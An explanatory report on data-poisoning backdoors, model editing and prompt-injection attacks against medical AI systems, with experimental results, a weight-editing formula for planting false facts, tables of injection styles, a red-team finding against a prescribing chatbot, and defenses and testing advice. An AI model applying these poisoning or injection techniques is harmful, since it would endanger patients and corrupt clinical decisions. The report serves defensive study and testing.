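No single weight in a neural network corresponds to the trigger, and training on clean data can partly remove the planted response to it, but attacks have still worked in experiments without much reducing accuracy on ordinary tests. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack called BadCLM on four clinical language models trained on MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. The attack succeeded 90% of the time when the trigger was present, and the models stayed accurate on clean records. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o, which scored about as well on medical exam questions after training on poisoned data as after training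 on clean data.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger training set did not protect models from a small number of poisoned documents, although developers used to assume it would. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

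The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success.

Training a model to produce gibberish is easy, though, and few attackers in the threat model would want that output. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

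Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from start to finish, with three stages of clean training after the poisoned one. The poisoned documents taught the models to issue a harmful computer command when their input contained a trigger. The researchers counted an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts at a request produced the command. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, attacks on the largest model succeeded for 92.7% of requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, but for only 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests, in a single training run.

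The number of poisoned documents an attack needs depends on what the attacker wants the model to do, what the trigger looks like and how much training follows, so 250 will not apply to every attack. Souly and colleagues' main result still holds for the simple backdoors they tested, which is enough to rule out dataset size as a defense.

*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* found that harmful recommendations rose with the share of fine-tuning examples that were poisoned. But if the dataset stayed the same size, the number of poisoned examples rose too, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. The share does seem to matter when the attacker only wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the loss of overall quality grew as a power of the poisoned share.

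Diluting poisoned training data with clean examples can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor when used alone, yet plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. Poisoned examples alone don't show whether the bad behavior goes with the trigger or with the task. Clean examples show the task without the trigger or the bad behavior, so the model learns to link the two.

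### Planting a false medical fact

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested poisoning without a trigger. They generated false medical articles with AI and put them into The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used to train language models. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they produced 150,000 articles within 24 hours. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (word fragments), or 0.001% of the text, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's answers increased by 4.8%, but scores on standard tests did not change.

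The effect is small next to a 90% backdoor, but it needs no trigger and could reach anyone who asks about vaccines.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and about four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful. That share would fall if harmful answers were rarer in everyday use than in the test. The filter can't check a claim the database doesn't cover, and it would probably miss an answer that is dangerous because it leaves something out.

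Someone who has the model file doesn't need to poison any data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, edited one layer of a language model, about 1.1% of its parameters, to plant false facts directly. They tested 1,025 of them. In simplified form, the layer multiplies a list of numbers k, which stands for a subject such as insulin, by a matrix W, and the result carries what the model "knows" about it. To replace that result with a false one, v*, the attacker changes the matrix:

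W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v*. For an unrelated subject, whose numbers don't overlap with k, the added term is zero and the answer stays the same, which is why the damage is so hard to find. When Han and colleagues reworded the questions, the edited models still repeated the false facts, while a general measure of language quality did not change. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2024 study of breast cancer notes, had also tested both poisoned training data and direct editing on the medical model BioGPT.

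### Ways in

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of entry points. It analyzes 41 earlier studies and presents eight attack scenarios, which the researchers constructed without attacking any deployed system. The scenarios cover a pneumonia detector, a clinical language model, operating-room scheduling, a cancer classifier that hospitals train jointly, fake patients, organ allocation, triage in a crisis and a supplier's model.

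The researchers conclude that 100–500 poisoned samples can be enough, typically with success rates of 60% or more, and that detection would commonly take 6–12 months and sometimes years. The sample range for medical images is based largely on tests with everyday pictures, and the detection times are expert judgment. The researchers rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios, low for three and high for none. In *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), published by his university, Karolinska Institutet, Abtahi said he was not suggesting that such attacks were happening now. The paper is best used as a list of places to check.

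Many imaging datasets take their labels from software that reads the radiologist's report, so anyone who can edit the report can change the label. Developers often train language models on people's rankings of the models' answers. In one of Abtahi's scenarios, an insider plants 100–200 false rankings among the 1,000–5,000 examples that a hospital uses to adapt a model.

Some public image datasets are only lists of web links. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that an attacker can buy the web addresses on such a list and serve different content from them. Checking each downloaded image against a fingerprint taken when the list was compiled would expose the swap.

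Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, so 0.13% of attempts would succeed. At that rate, planting 250 documents would mean trying about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. They also trained models on comments that favored one company over a rival, with Pfizer and Moderna as one pair. The larger models kept less than 15% of the effect after later training. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, but they planted a rule with a trigger rather than a general preference.

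**Joint training.** In *federated learning*, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which averages them. Patient records never leave the hospital, so nobody else can inspect them. With 50 hospitals, each one's changes count for a fiftieth of the average, but a dishonest hospital can offset this by multiplying its changes by 50. The server can cap the size of each hospital's changes, or use the median instead of the average so that one extreme value has little influence. The attacker can respond by keeping its changes within the normal range and repeating the attack over many rounds. The median also tends to discard legitimate changes that only one hospital can contribute, such as those that help the model recognize a rare cancer.

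Abtahi and colleagues are especially concerned about the European Health Data Space, which they describe as linking the health data of about 450 million people in 27 countries through federated learning. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, so it still has time to require such protections.

Han and colleagues describe how research groups commonly download a model, adapt it and upload the result for others. One bad upload can therefore spread to many hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a supplier's poisoned model reaching between 50 and 200 institutions. Building a model in-house offers little protection, because in-house teams usually start from someone else's model. *SCOUT* (2025) notes that medical institutions often fine-tune small models themselves to keep their records on site.

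If a renewal service like Utah's retrained its model on its own past approvals, treating each as correct, a patient who got a renewal with false answers would be teaching the model to accept such answers. If 250 false cases got through and physicians reviewed 5% of renewals, they would see about a dozen. Even if they caught all of those, nearly 240 would go into the next training set unless the physicians' findings led to a search for similar cases. The safest rule is to retrain only on decisions that a clinician has reviewed, but at a 5% review rate this discards most of the data.

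In the fake-patient scenario, an outside attacker uses the same route. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that the attacker could pay 200–500 people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms, for $20,000–200,000 in total, and wait for a hospital to train on the records. They rate their confidence in this scenario as low. The scheme also seems hard to keep secret with several hundred people involved.

### What a random inspection finds

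The obvious defense is to look through the data. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned images among a million, or 0.025%. The chance that a random check of n images includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.00025)ⁿ

This is about 22% for 1,000 images and about 92% for 10,000. At a minute per image, 10,000 would take a specialist around four weeks.

An inspector may miss a poisoned image even when the sample includes one. If the inspector recognizes only one in ten, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 10,000 images falls to 22%, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 120,000.

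Honest labeling mistakes make planted errors harder to recognize. If 2% of the labels are honest mistakes, checking 10,000 images will reveal about 200 of these and two or three planted errors, so a wrong label alone is weak evidence of an attack. Some published attacks alter only the image and leave every label correct. Clarke and colleagues also found that an example that seems harmless on its own can help plant a backdoor when combined with others.

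Knowing where to look helps far more than inspecting more images. Abtahi and colleagues give an example in which all 250 poisoned images come from one of 50 hospitals, each contributing 20,000 images. The poisoned share is 0.025% overall but 1.25% at that hospital, so checking 200 of its images has a 92% chance of including a poisoned one. Without a suspect, the same 92% chance requires checking 200 images from every hospital, or 10,000 in total, though finding a poisoned image this way does show which hospital to investigate next.

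### Comparing the defenses

| Defense | Works best against | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Files that someone added or swapped after collection | False data from a genuine contributor |
| Limits on each contributor | One insider or one hospital | Several people or accounts working together |
| Outlier search | Examples that differ from the rest | Ordinary-looking text and images |
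| Trigger search | A small, fixed mark | A common phrase, or a combination of patient traits |
| Clean test set split by patient group | Errors aimed at one group | Any trigger that the test set doesn't contain |
| Retraining without the suspect data | Poison whose source is known | Poison left in the data or in the starting model |

Provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and what was done to it, should come first because the other defenses depend on it. Without this record, nobody can limit what a contributor supplies or later remove one hospital's images. The record should name each example's source, its labeler and every later change.

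Limiting each contributor to just under 250 examples may not prevent planted errors, and it would exclude most of the data from a hospital with 20,000 useful images. In one set of experiments 100 documents were too few to succeed, but that doesn't prove that 100 is always safe. A better way to limit influence over labels is to have three people label each case independently and use the majority's answer. A single dishonest labeler then can't change a result on which the other two agree. This triples the cost of labeling, so a developer might use it only for the diagnoses that would do most harm if wrong.

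An outlier search examines how the model represents each training example internally and flags the most unusual ones. *SCOUT* tests a filter that removes suspicious examples before fine-tuning. Filtering and inspection work well together. If a search flags the most unusual 1% of a million images, including all 250 poisoned ones, then 2.5% of the flagged images are poisoned. A random check of 100 flagged images would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. The search will also flag images of patients with rare diseases or unusual anatomy, so deleting every flagged image would make the model worse for the people it already serves least well. The documents that Hu and colleagues planted would probably not stand out, because they read like routine technical notes.

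To search for the trigger, software takes the finished model and calculates, for each possible output, the smallest change that would push nearly every image toward that output. If one output needs a far smaller change than the others, somebody may have planted a trigger for it. But this is not proof of sabotage, because Wang and colleagues' attack on tissue-slide models showed that one faint pattern can mislead a model that nobody has poisoned.

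A clean test set needs to come from a different source than the training data, or the same person may have corrupted both. Splitting the results by patient group can reveal a targeted error that barely changes the overall figure. Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 20 of them from one small group, and the model normally finds 90% of cases. If poisoning makes it miss 60% of the cases it would otherwise have found in that group, the number found there falls from 18 to about 7, but overall detection falls only from 90% to 88.9%, which could easily be due to chance.

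Testing many patient groups separately produces false alarms. With 40 groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, about two would look abnormal by chance. Abtahi and colleagues worry that hospitals would mistake a planted error for a known health disparity. In either case, the model is unsafe for the affected patients, so the hospital should stop relying on it for them while it looks for the cause.

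Retraining from scratch without the poisoned data removes the error, but only if someone knows which data to leave out. Further training on clean data takes less compute but is unreliable. It weakened the language-switching backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues, but the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted with the folder name remained after all three stages.

### Whether privacy law hides the attacker

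Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to detect. Detecting a group of fake patients, for instance, requires comparing visits across many people, and hospitals often avoid such analysis for fear of breaking HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or the GDPR, the broader European law. An earlier version of the paper, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025), made the stronger claim that these laws might "shield attackers from detection".

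However, the published paper acknowledges that both laws allow hospitals to process data for health-care operations and legitimate security purposes, and it calls the difficulties "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". A hospital would have to document its reasons, restrict who sees the results and make sure that it doesn't single out patients by race or disability. That takes work, but most of the checks in the table use only records that the developer already holds for training.

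Privacy protections interfere with these checks most in joint training, where the obstacle is largely technical. Some systems encrypt each hospital's changes to the model so that the server sees only the total, which prevents it from spotting a hospital whose changes look wrong. Participants could instead let a trusted auditor see individual changes, with a small loss of privacy. The law may still influence that choice, and Abtahi and colleagues advise hospitals to consult a lawyer.

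Abtahi told Karolinska Institutet that the EU AI Act's rules on data governance, record-keeping and cybersecurity for high-risk systems should help but won't prevent poisoning on their own.

### Accepting a model from a supplier

A hospital that buys a model can rarely see the training data, so it has to rely on the supplier's records and its own tests. It can ask where the data came from, which earlier model the supplier started with, who could change the labels, and whether the supplier will tell customers if it later finds poisoned data. A digital signature on the file shows only that the file hasn't changed since the supplier released it. For a free model, the hospital should download the file from the original publisher and check its fingerprint against the published one. This would expose an edit like the one Han and colleagues made. If a third party has adapted the model, there may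 be no trustworthy original to compare it with.

Testing should cover the final version of the model, including all the hospital's own adaptations. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor hardly showed in the raw model because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions in the agent's format. The backdoor appeared only after the first stage of fine-tuning on clean data. A hospital that tested the supplier's model, found nothing and then fine-tuned it could put a working backdoor into service.

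The hospital can also run a second supplier's model on the same cases and examine where the two disagree. Abtahi and colleagues recommend a more elaborate version of this check, but they call it unvalidated and have not assessed its cost. Some disagreement is normal, since they report that even expert radiologists differ on about 3–5% of cases. At 4%, a trial of 10,000 scans would produce 400 disagreements, so the hospital would look for clusters in one patient group or from one scanner. The comparison is less useful if both suppliers started from the same public model, because both products may have inherited the same backdoor.

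## Testing whether inserted text can steer a language model

*Prompt injection* means adding text to a language model's input to change what the model does or decides. An attacker doesn't need access to the model or its training data, and doesn't have to do the calculations that adversarial noise requires. Anyone who can type into a chat window, send a clinic a letter or write in a patient's record can attempt it.

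### Why instructions and records run together

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens. Before each answer, the software builds this sequence from the company's instructions, the patient's message, the record and any documents it has looked up. The model then calculates which token is likely to come next, given everything before it. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the company's instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the priority is a tendency learned from examples, so it can fail.

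Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. A well-written program sends a database the command and the patient's name separately, so the database stores the name as a name even if it looks like a command. Language models have no separate channel for instructions. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, calls this a fundamental flaw of the technology.

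In medicine, a firm boundary between instructions and data would solve only part of the problem, because the record is supposed to influence the decision. If a note reports a penicillin allergy, the model should avoid penicillin. A false note can steer the model in the same way without containing any instruction.

An attacker may never use the system. In *Prompt injection attacks*, a commentary by a family doctor, Armitage (2025) describes AI agents that process a clinic's incoming letters and arrange tests. He compares them with Microsoft's office assistant. Researchers found a flaw in that assistant that let an outsider extract private data by sending an email, without anyone clicking on it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Text inserted in a referral letter could reach a clinic's agent in the same way.

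### Typed messages, retrieved documents and images

The highest success rates come from text inserted into the user's own message. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) reports 216 simulated conversations between a patient and one of three small commercial models. The researchers ran each of 12 scenarios three times per model with an attack and three times without. In the attack runs, their software altered the patient's message partway through the conversation, before it reached the model, as a malicious browser extension might. They counted an attack as successful if the model's next recommendation was unsafe.

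The language model gave the bad advice in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and 4 of 108 unattacked ones. Two turns later, 69% of the attacked conversations still contained the bad advice. In 45 of the successful attacks, the model recommended red ginseng, an herbal remedy, so the 94.4% figure sounds worse than it is. Without the ginseng conversations, the attack still succeeded in 57 of 63 (90%), and these involved opioids, dangerous drug combinations and drugs that harm a fetus.

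The researchers also tried to make three leading models of 2025 recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient. They succeeded in all five attempts with each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%, so the results show that the attack can work on such models but not how often. The route is also a little odd, because someone who controls the patient's browser could simply show a false answer on the screen without using the model.

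Text in a retrieved document is a more realistic danger for a hospital. Many systems search a library of guidelines or research papers and add what they find to the text the model reads. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) is a benchmark that compares this route with typed attacks. Most of its 9,697 cases are harmless or borderline questions. Only 1,226 are attacks, with 644 in the user's message and 582 in a retrieved document. Another language model grades the harm in each answer from 0 to 4.

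Across 13 models, typed attacks produced severe harm (grade 3 or 4) in 64–99% of cases, and attacks in retrieved documents did so in 2–64%. Including moderate harm raises the range for documents to 53–92%. Poisoned documents therefore often corrupted the answer, but less often in a way that could seriously injure the patient.

These rates are rough. The published results come from 8,515 graded answers across 13 models and five defense settings, or only 131 attacks per combination. About 27% of the grades were unreadable, and the researchers counted those answers as harmful, which is cautious for a safety test but probably makes the models look worse than they are. In every document test, the poisoned document is also already in the model's input. If the search retrieved that document for only one relevant question in ten, the attack would succeed a tenth as often.

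Inserted text can also be part of an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) ran 594 attacks on four models from 2024, using 18 images of confirmed cancers. They instructed the models to report a healthy organ, placing the instruction in the image, in the image before it, or in the accompanying text. GPT-4o missed 22% of the tumors without the instruction and 89% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%. Text too small or faint for a person to notice worked about as well as obvious text on two of the models, though faint text mostly failed on Claude 3 Opus.

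These general-purpose models were poor at reading scans even without the attack, and hospitals shouldn't use them for diagnosis. But the attack took little skill, and that finding carries over to better models. It needed only a sentence, whereas the attacks on image classifiers described earlier needed a gradient or hundreds of tries.

### Commands and false claims

An inserted command is an instruction to the model, so a detector can look for wording that does not belong in a medical record. A false claim, such as a made-up guideline exception or specialist opinion, is much harder to spot because it can look exactly like what clinicians write every day.

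Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how far such claims mislead models in *MedMisBench*. They took 10,932 medical questions and wrote a false statement supporting each wrong answer, for a total of 48,889 statements. They tested 11 model configurations, including commercial models released in early 2026. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% on the plain questions to 38.0% when one false statement accompanied each question. Of the answers that had been right, 51.5% became wrong.

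The effect of a false statement depended heavily on its stated source. Statements presented as a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure reversed 69.5% of correct answers, and those with no stated source reversed 65.2%. Statements presented as the patient's own belief reversed only 18.5%. Invented exceptions and altered thresholds had a larger effect than irrelevant details.

More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. It lowered the attack's success rate from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4 but raised it from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Warning that the added material might be false cut the success rate by 10–14 percentage points in the three models tested. Web search cut it from 81.5% to 16.1% for a strong model on the hardest questions, but a weaker model with the same tool still failed 40.7% of the time.

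Some of the benchmark's "failures" may be reasonable changes of answer. Clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of items and judged that the original answer was still correct after the insertion in only 84% of them. In a second sample of 89 answers, the reviewers judged that 38.2% were wrong, had incorporated the false claim and could cause serious harm. That figure is not the share of attacks that would seriously harm someone, because 75 of the 89 answers were wrong, well above the benchmark's overall failure rate.

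### Whether a team of models resists better

Some developers have several language models discuss a case, in the hope that one will catch another's mistake. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested whether this protects against inserted text. They used two such systems. MDAgents judges how complex a case is and assigns it to a single model or a team, while MedAgents has several "specialists" discuss every case until they agree. They compared both with a model working alone, using Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, two models that anyone can download. (They ran MedAgents only with Qwen in this comparison.)

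The main test used 591 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random and added one passage supporting it to the end of the patient's record. They repeated this with eight kinds of passage, two that give commands and six that persuade. The attacker wrote the text once, without seeing the system's answer. They defined success as follows:

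attack success rate = cases that switched to the attacker's answer ÷ cases the system had answered correctly without the attack

This leaves out questions the system would have got wrong anyway, since such questions inflated some of the image results described earlier. It also leaves out switches from one wrong answer to another, so it slightly understates the damage.

With Llama, the attacks succeeded in 52.2% of cases against the single model and 60.9% against MDAgents, so discussion did harm. With Qwen, the rates were 28.7% for the single model, 26.8% for MDAgents and 21.7% for MedAgents, so discussion made almost no difference in MDAgents and helped somewhat in MedAgents.

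Having several models vote can add little protection against inserted text. If a passage independently fools each of three models 30% of the time, it fools a majority 21.6% of the time, but if the individual rate is 60%, the majority rate rises to 64.8%, which is worse than using one model. The models' errors also aren't independent, because they all read the same passage. In MDAgents with Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of the records without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one.

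The table gives success rates against MDAgents. PromptArmor, the strongest existing defense in the study, uses a language model to look for injected text and delete it. The last column gives the rates for the researchers' own defense.

| Inserted passage | Qwen, no defense | Llama, no defense | Llama, PromptArmor | Llama, new defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to give the answer | 57.6% | 99.8% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
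| Command to play a character who ignores evidence | 6.6% | 97.1% | 2.3% | 15.2% |
| Smooth transition from the case to the wrong answer | 19.7% | 49.9% | 32.0% | 3.1% |
| Invented study | 23.7% | 74.6% | 54.9% | 4.0% |
| False expert consensus | 38.3% | 53.4% | 43.5% | 5.6% |
| Fake alert from hospital software | 23.9% | 34.7% | 21.4% | 6.2% |
| Opinion of a self-described specialist | 6.2% | 35.8% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
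| Wrong answer presented as the logical conclusion | 38.1% | 41.8% | 33.3% | 5.4% |
| All eight | 26.8% | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

PromptArmor stopped nearly all the commands but missed many of the false claims. Other defenses were less effective, and warning the model about injected instructions had no effect on MDAgents with Llama. A version of Llama trained to resist injection still followed the attacker in 54.7% of cases, and its accuracy without an attack was 61.9%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary version. Two detectors lowered the attack's success rate to about 37% by blocking answers for any record they flagged. An attacker who only wanted to cause delay could trigger this blocking by putting an obvious command in every record.

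### Checking each judgment against the findings

When a system had followed an inserted passage, the researchers gave the same model the passage separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. The model rejected the passage in 84–89% of these cases. It was evidently able to recognize the claim as unsupported but did not do so while answering the original question.

Their defense builds on this by adding a separate check after the system has answered:

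1. **Separate.** A small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding (something reported, measured or done) or a judgment (a diagnosis, recommendation, instruction or general medical claim). Unclear sentences count as judgments.
2. **Screen.** A larger model asks whether any judgment in the record supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
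3. **Check.** The larger model compares each judgment with the findings and its own medical knowledge. It does not see the system's answer, and its instructions are to ignore who supposedly made the claim.
4. **Decide again.** The software deletes the judgments that failed, and the system answers from what is left.

One case involves a newborn whose mother has HIV. MDAgents correctly recommended zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection, until the researchers inserted a note claiming that experts had agreed on reassurance alone. Because the mother had a detectable level of virus in her blood, which puts the baby at high risk, the check kept a true statement about that risk and deleted the false note. MDAgents then recommended zidovudine again.

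Across all eight attacks, the defense lowered the success rate against MDAgents from 26.8% to 3.7% with Qwen and from 60.9% to 7.4% with Llama. Accuracy without an attack changed by less than a percentage point, and the extra processing cost about $2 per 1,000 records. Without the separation in the first step, the false expert consensus succeeded in 33–40% of cases instead of 10%, because the inserted text could serve as evidence for itself.

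As the table shows, the new defense was weaker than PromptArmor against commands. Running both would probably work better than either alone, though nobody seems to have tested that.

The defense also removes correct advice. With a true expert note in the record, MDAgents with Qwen answered 98% of the MedQA questions correctly, but only 93% after the defense removed the notes it couldn't confirm. On the hardest set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defense lowered it to 52%. Because the model keeps only advice it can verify, it loses help on the cases it is least able to answer alone. In a hospital, those might be rare diseases for which someone had consulted a specialist.

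Attackers succeed more often when they can retry. The researchers let a language model rewrite its passage up to five times, seeing the answer after each attempt. It eventually succeeded in 27–35% of cases with the defense in place and 54–84% without it. A clinic that resubmits a refused request to Medicare's WISeR program has a similar chance to revise its text after seeing a decision.

With the defense on, the share of harmful answers on MPIB's 582 document attacks fell from 27–33% to 12–20%. Severe harm fell more sharply for MDAgents with Llama, from 10.0% to 2.1%. The defense probably worked less well here because MPIB built these questions from medical research papers, so many may offer few patient findings to check a claim against. MPIB's own defenses changed the harmful share by at most five percentage points, and sometimes raised it.

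### When the findings are forged

The check relies on the findings being true, and Sakib and colleagues state that forged findings are outside its scope. In the newborn's case, the evidence against the false note was the mother's detectable virus. If someone changed that laboratory result to "undetectable", the check would lose its best evidence against the note. It could even delete a doctor's genuine warning because the altered findings no longer supported it.

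Forging a number is different from disguising a recommendation as a finding, which the researchers did test and which succeeded in only 3–5% of cases with the defense on. A forged number belongs among the findings, and medical knowledge can't show that a plausible potassium result is someone else's.

The problem is especially difficult for a renewal service like Utah's, because most of its findings are the patient's own answers. A patient who falsely denies bleeding supplies a false finding rather than a false judgment. The low success rate of patient-framed claims in MedMisBench doesn't show that models would resist such answers, because those claims were mistaken beliefs about medicine, which a model can check against what it knows. Detecting a false answer, like detecting a false glucose reading, requires an independent source.

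### The Doctronic finding and the replies

In March 2026, Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported that Mindgard had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling the dose of an opioid painkiller, and that this kind of manipulation could affect the chatbot's medical summaries. A clinician may not question such a summary, since people tend to trust a machine's output.

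Mindgard reported the flaws to the company in January. According to Axios, Mindgard received an automated message that the issue was resolved, wrote back that the flaws remained, and found its request closed again two days later.

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied that the Utah pilot runs on a structurally different system, which gets the patient's drug list from medical records, checks doses against outside databases and reports unusual behavior to a physician. He also pointed to the pilot's fixed list of eligible drugs and its bans on new prescriptions and dose changes. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic excludes controlled substances from all its programs "regardless of what appears in a conversation or generated note". Utah's AI office agreed that the finding did not reflect the pilot's system, and said it had designed the safeguards because it already knew of such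 risks. Garraghan said that Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that a different version existed.

The reply is convincing about opioids, because if ordinary code compares every order with a fixed list, nothing the chatbot writes can add a drug to that list. Pavelle's remark to MedCity News that he knew of no large black market for statins is less convincing, because resale is only one motive. The list also includes the blood thinner apixaban, which a patient might want to keep taking after it has become dangerous, and that renewal would pass both the list and the dose check.

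Doctronic also relies on the second language model, which it calls a guardian, to check each conversation. Clusmann and colleagues tested a similar check, in which a second copy of each model looked for malicious content and corrected the answer, but this did not help three of their four models. The separate check by Sakib and colleagues worked much better, but it compared specific claims with evidence kept apart from them. Whether the guardian helps probably depends on whether it has access to the pharmacy data or only to the conversation.

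### Limits outside the model

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026), a software developer, measured how much protection comes from limiting what an agent can access and do when the model itself remains easy to fool. Kearns ran the same attacks, with five small commercial models, on two designs of an application that writes hospital reports, including whether a patient has Covid-19. In the original design, one agent had every tool and all the data. In the redesign, several agents each had only the data and tools for their part of the job, and ordinary software blocked any other action.

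The redesign stopped all the attacks that tried to misuse a tool (7 of 25 had succeeded before) or replace the whole report (10 of 25), and no attack extracted a patient's record. But it did little to prevent false diagnoses. Attacks placed in the record's text fields changed the Covid-19 result in 23 of 30 trials (76.7%) before the redesign and 22 of 30 (73.3%) after it. These attacks needed no extra permissions, because reporting a diagnosis was the agent's job.

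Kearns wrote, ran and scored the attacks alone and sorted them by goal after seeing the results, so the exact figures need confirmation. But the difference between the two groups is large and makes sense. Permissions limit which actions a steered model can take, but here the model had to be able to take the harmful action.

| Limit | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Leaks and actions outside the task | A false conclusion within the task |
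| Fixed drug list | Any drug that isn't on it | The wrong renewal of a listed drug |
| Dose limits in ordinary code | Doses above a maximum, or different from the last prescription | An allowed dose that is wrong for this patient |
| Notes that label their sources | Inserted text posing as a laboratory result or specialist's opinion | False data from a genuine source, or from a stolen account |

A maximum dose is a weak check because it can allow a dose that is too high for a particular patient. Doctors commonly prescribe apixaban at 5 mg twice a day for an irregular heartbeat, but some patients who are old, weigh little or have poor kidney function should take 2.5 mg twice a day. A limit of 10 mg a day would allow the higher dose for everyone. For renewals, a stricter check can require the drug, strength and schedule to match the pharmacy's record exactly. This would still approve a renewal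 for a patient whose kidneys have failed since the last prescription, so the code should also require a recent kidney test result, taken directly from the laboratory.

A summary might label each line as typed by the patient, sent by the laboratory or copied from an outside letter. These labels help only if ordinary software attaches them, because inserted text could change labels written by the language model. Such a change may matter, since in MedMisBench a false claim did nearly four times as much damage when it was attributed to an authority as when it came from a patient.

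Kearns proposes, but has not tested, a related safeguard for the reports. After the model finishes writing, ordinary code would fill in values from trusted tools, such as the program that reads the chest X-ray, and flag any sentence that disagreed with them. This would suit a laboratory value or a dose, but a question like "is this patient stable enough for another 90 days?" has no trusted value to copy in.

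### Running the test

The tester should use the whole product, with its drug list, dose checks and other limits switched on, and record what it does as well as what it writes. If the chatbot writes that it will prescribe an opioid but the software blocks the prescription, the flaw is worth fixing but is much less serious than if the prescription had reached the pharmacy.

Patient messages, uploaded images, letters, record fields and retrieved documents can all bring in outside text, so each needs its own test cases. Half of the inserted passages could be commands and half false claims, written with clinicians so that they sound like real notes. Some cases should contain a true note, because otherwise a system that ignores every specialist would score very well. Others should contain forged findings, to test whether the system consults any source that the attacker doesn't control.

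If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries). This is weak evidence about an attacker who can revise the text after each refusal, so the tester should allow as many attempts as the real service does. The tester should also repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or its settings. Turning up the reasoning on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, raised its accuracy on plain questions from 71.0% to 77.6% but also made false claims far more effective, which a check of accuracy alone would have missed.

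## Detecting tampering in a running system and acting on an alarm

Some checks can prove that a file, message or program has changed since a known moment. Others can only suggest a problem, because an input looks odd or a rate has changed. A hospital needs both, since the first kind cannot detect data that were false from the start, and most alarms from the second kind are false.

### Hashes and signatures

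A file's fingerprint is called a *hash*. A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a fixed-length number, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same number. Changing one pixel of an image changes about half the bits in its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

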